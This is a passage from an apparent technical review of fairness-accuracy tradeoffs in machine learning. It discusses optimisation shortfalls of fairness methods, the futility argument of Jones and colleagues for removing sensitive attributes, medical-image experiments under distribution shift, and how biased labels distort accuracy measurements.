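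Exponentiated gradient, a method that constrains the classifier directly, came much closer to the frontier. When Matsui Smola and Smola gave it the same goal as their program and a strict fairness limit, it matched the program's signal on Adult with 0.95 to 1.08 times the unfairness. The ratio ranged from 0.97 to 1.45 on COMPAS and from 1.04 to 1.89 on the census data. Exponentiated gradient sometimes beat the program on new data, so the computed frontier is an estimate and only the straight line is a strict limit.

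Other comparisons also suggest that poor optimisation causes part of the usual loss in accuracy. In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) designed an encoder that can be optimised exactly. It computes z with kernels, and its objective rewards dependence between z and y and penalises dependence between z and s, both measured with a simplified HSIC. Solving a single eigenvalue problem gives both the best encoder and the best number of coordinates for z, which falls as the penalty grows.

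Sadeghi and colleagues predicted employment from 2018 census data for Washington State and New York, with age as the sensitive attribute. Adversarial encoders, including those of Xie and colleagues and Madras and colleagues, gave less accurate predictions at the same level of fairness, and their results varied considerably between runs. A neural network trained with an ordinary HSIC penalty also did worse than the exact solution. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to gradual training, which may not find the best encoder even when the penalty is sound. Their own frontier between accuracy and fairness is optimal only for their kind of encoder and measure of dependence, so a better tradeoff may be possible.

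Deleting age from the inputs made the trade-off between accuracy and leakage slightly worse, which Sadeghi and colleagues attribute to the lost information. An encoder that receives age as an input can also use it to cancel the information about age in the other columns.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on Adult for a method that searches for good trade-offs during training. Decision rules calculated after training from the probabilities of a simple logistic regression were clearly better. They were more accurate even without a fairness requirement, because the first method's model did not exactly reproduce the best cut-off rule.

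Adding a fairness penalty to the average training loss can also leave some people worse off for no benefit. On three datasets, *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared models trained this way with the best attainable combinations of losses across groups. As the weight on the penalty changed, the models moved well away from those combinations, so a different model could have served at least one group better without serving any other group worse.

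Poor optimisation is more common in some methods than in others. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) estimated the best attainable trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity on COMPAS, with a margin for statistical uncertainty, and measured the share of each method's results that were clearly worse. That share was 75% for one penalty method, between 17% and 33% for three others, and zero for an adversarial method. The test used only a tenth of an already small dataset, so the zero may mean only that the shortfall was too small to detect.

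*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) separates two limits. The first is the best any model could achieve with the available data, and the second is the best that the relationship between y and s would permit if the data imposed no restriction. A model that falls short of the first limit needs better optimisation, while going beyond it towards the second requires better data. Over 1,000 pretrained image models were far from the best attainable combinations of accuracy and fairness. Nobody had adjusted these models for fairness on the tasks tested, so the result shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't measure how well defences work.

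### When removal is free or even helps

If y and s are independent, the base-rate gap is zero and none of these bounds requires any loss. Removing a pure nuisance variable can improve predictions. In the Yale B photographs, hiding the lighting made people easier to recognise. Removal can also help if y and s correlate in the training data but not in the data the model will be used on. In the pneumonia experiment of Makar and colleagues, weights and an MMD penalty raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.75 on data without the correlation with sex.

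*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for someone who cares about accuracy, removing the sensitive attribute makes sense only when the training and test data come from different distributions. The paper's futility result is that when both come from the same distribution, removal cannot be both effective (hiding something an ordinary encoder would reveal) and harmless (losing nothing useful).

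The argument again separates an image's disease features from its group features, and has three steps:

1. An ordinary encoder keeps exactly what helps it predict the label. If it keeps group features, they must improve the prediction even when the disease features are known. Removal can therefore be effective only if the group features are useful in the training data.
2. A representation that is independent of the group can use only the disease features. Removal can therefore be harmless only if the group features are useless in the test data.
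3. If both datasets have the same distribution, the group features cannot be useful in one and useless in the other.

Both assumptions can fail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary encoder may keep useless group features if it has too little data or training, and that removing them might then help by simplifying the task. They doubt this matters for large models trained on large datasets, but the small networks in Song and Shmatikov's single-race experiment did keep such features.

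Removing group information from a representation need not reduce accuracy, even when the prediction depends on group features, because an encoder can combine those features with others. Suppose a patch on a scan is dark in ill people and light in healthy people in group A, and the reverse in group B. Half of each group is ill, and the scan also reveals the group. The diagnosis then requires both the patch and the group. An ordinary encoder might pass both to the classifier, but another could combine them and output only the diagnosis. This representation would be independent of the group, because both groups have the same rate of illness, and would lose no accuracy as long as the data distribution stays the same.

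The futility result holds if the base rates differ and the group can be determined from the input. Predicted risks that are correct on average within each group must then differ between groups, so z cannot both preserve them and be independent of s. Even without these assumptions, if there is enough data and training goes well, an encoder that must remove s may match the accuracy of an unrestricted encoder on similar data but cannot exceed it.

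### Medical images with and without a shift

Jones and colleagues tested their argument with 660 training runs on the eleven combinations of medical images and attributes listed earlier. They compared an ordinary network with one that had an adversary, and repeated the comparison with an adversarial method that works within labels.

When the test images came from the same source as the training images, the adversary lowered accuracy or left it about the same, for both groups in every combination. The loss was largest where the images revealed least about the group. Jones and colleagues suggest that in these images, the features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing one damages the other. The settings may also have contributed, because they used the same ones on all the datasets and chose them so that the adversary did little better than always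 guessing the larger group. That may be more pressure than an encoder needs when images contain little information about the group.

For the tests under a shift, they altered the training images of one group in three ways and tested on unaltered images:

| Change to half of the sick people in one group | Effect of the adversary compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Blurred their images | Raised accuracy for the altered group if images clearly revealed the group |
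| Removed them from the dataset | Little benefit |
| Relabelled them as healthy | Little benefit |

Across all three changes, the adversary did better the easier the group was to recognise from the images. On chest X-rays, where the group is easy to recognise, it tended to help the altered group without harming the other. Where the group was hard to recognise, the adversary made predictions substantially worse for both groups. The label-conditional method showed the same trends.

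These tests measure accuracy against the original diagnoses, which the researchers treated as unbiased. The researchers had to create the shifts themselves because real pairs of biased training data and unbiased test data are rare. As they point out, anyone with unbiased data could train on it instead. Their results therefore show that removal can help under a shift, but not how often it helps under real shifts.

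It is impossible to tell from the training data whether a correlation will persist. Jones and Glocker stress that opposite causal explanations can fit the same dataset. If women in a dataset have a disease more often for biological reasons, a model that ignores this difference will make avoidable errors at other hospitals too. But if the difference comes from how one hospital referred its patients, ignoring it will help elsewhere.

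### Accuracy against which label?

A loss of accuracy means the predictions match the recorded label less often. If that label is biased, the predictions may be no worse, or even better. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of selecting people for their potential when the records contain only their university grades. In simulated data, where the true label was known, a fair decision rule scored lower than an unfair one on the recorded label. On the true label, the two scored about the same, and the fair rule discriminated much less.

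Accuracy losses on Adult are measured against recorded income. This is the right standard for a bank that wants to know what its clients earn, but not for an employer who wants to know what applicants can do, if pay discrimination caused part of the income gap between men and women. COMPAS counts only the reoffending that the authorities found out about, so its figures have a similar problem if the police watch one group more closely.

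Removing the sensitive attribute is not necessarily the right remedy, even when the label is biased. Jones and colleagues relabelled half of the sick people in one group as healthy and found that adversarial removal still brought little benefit when they measured accuracy against the correct diagnoses.
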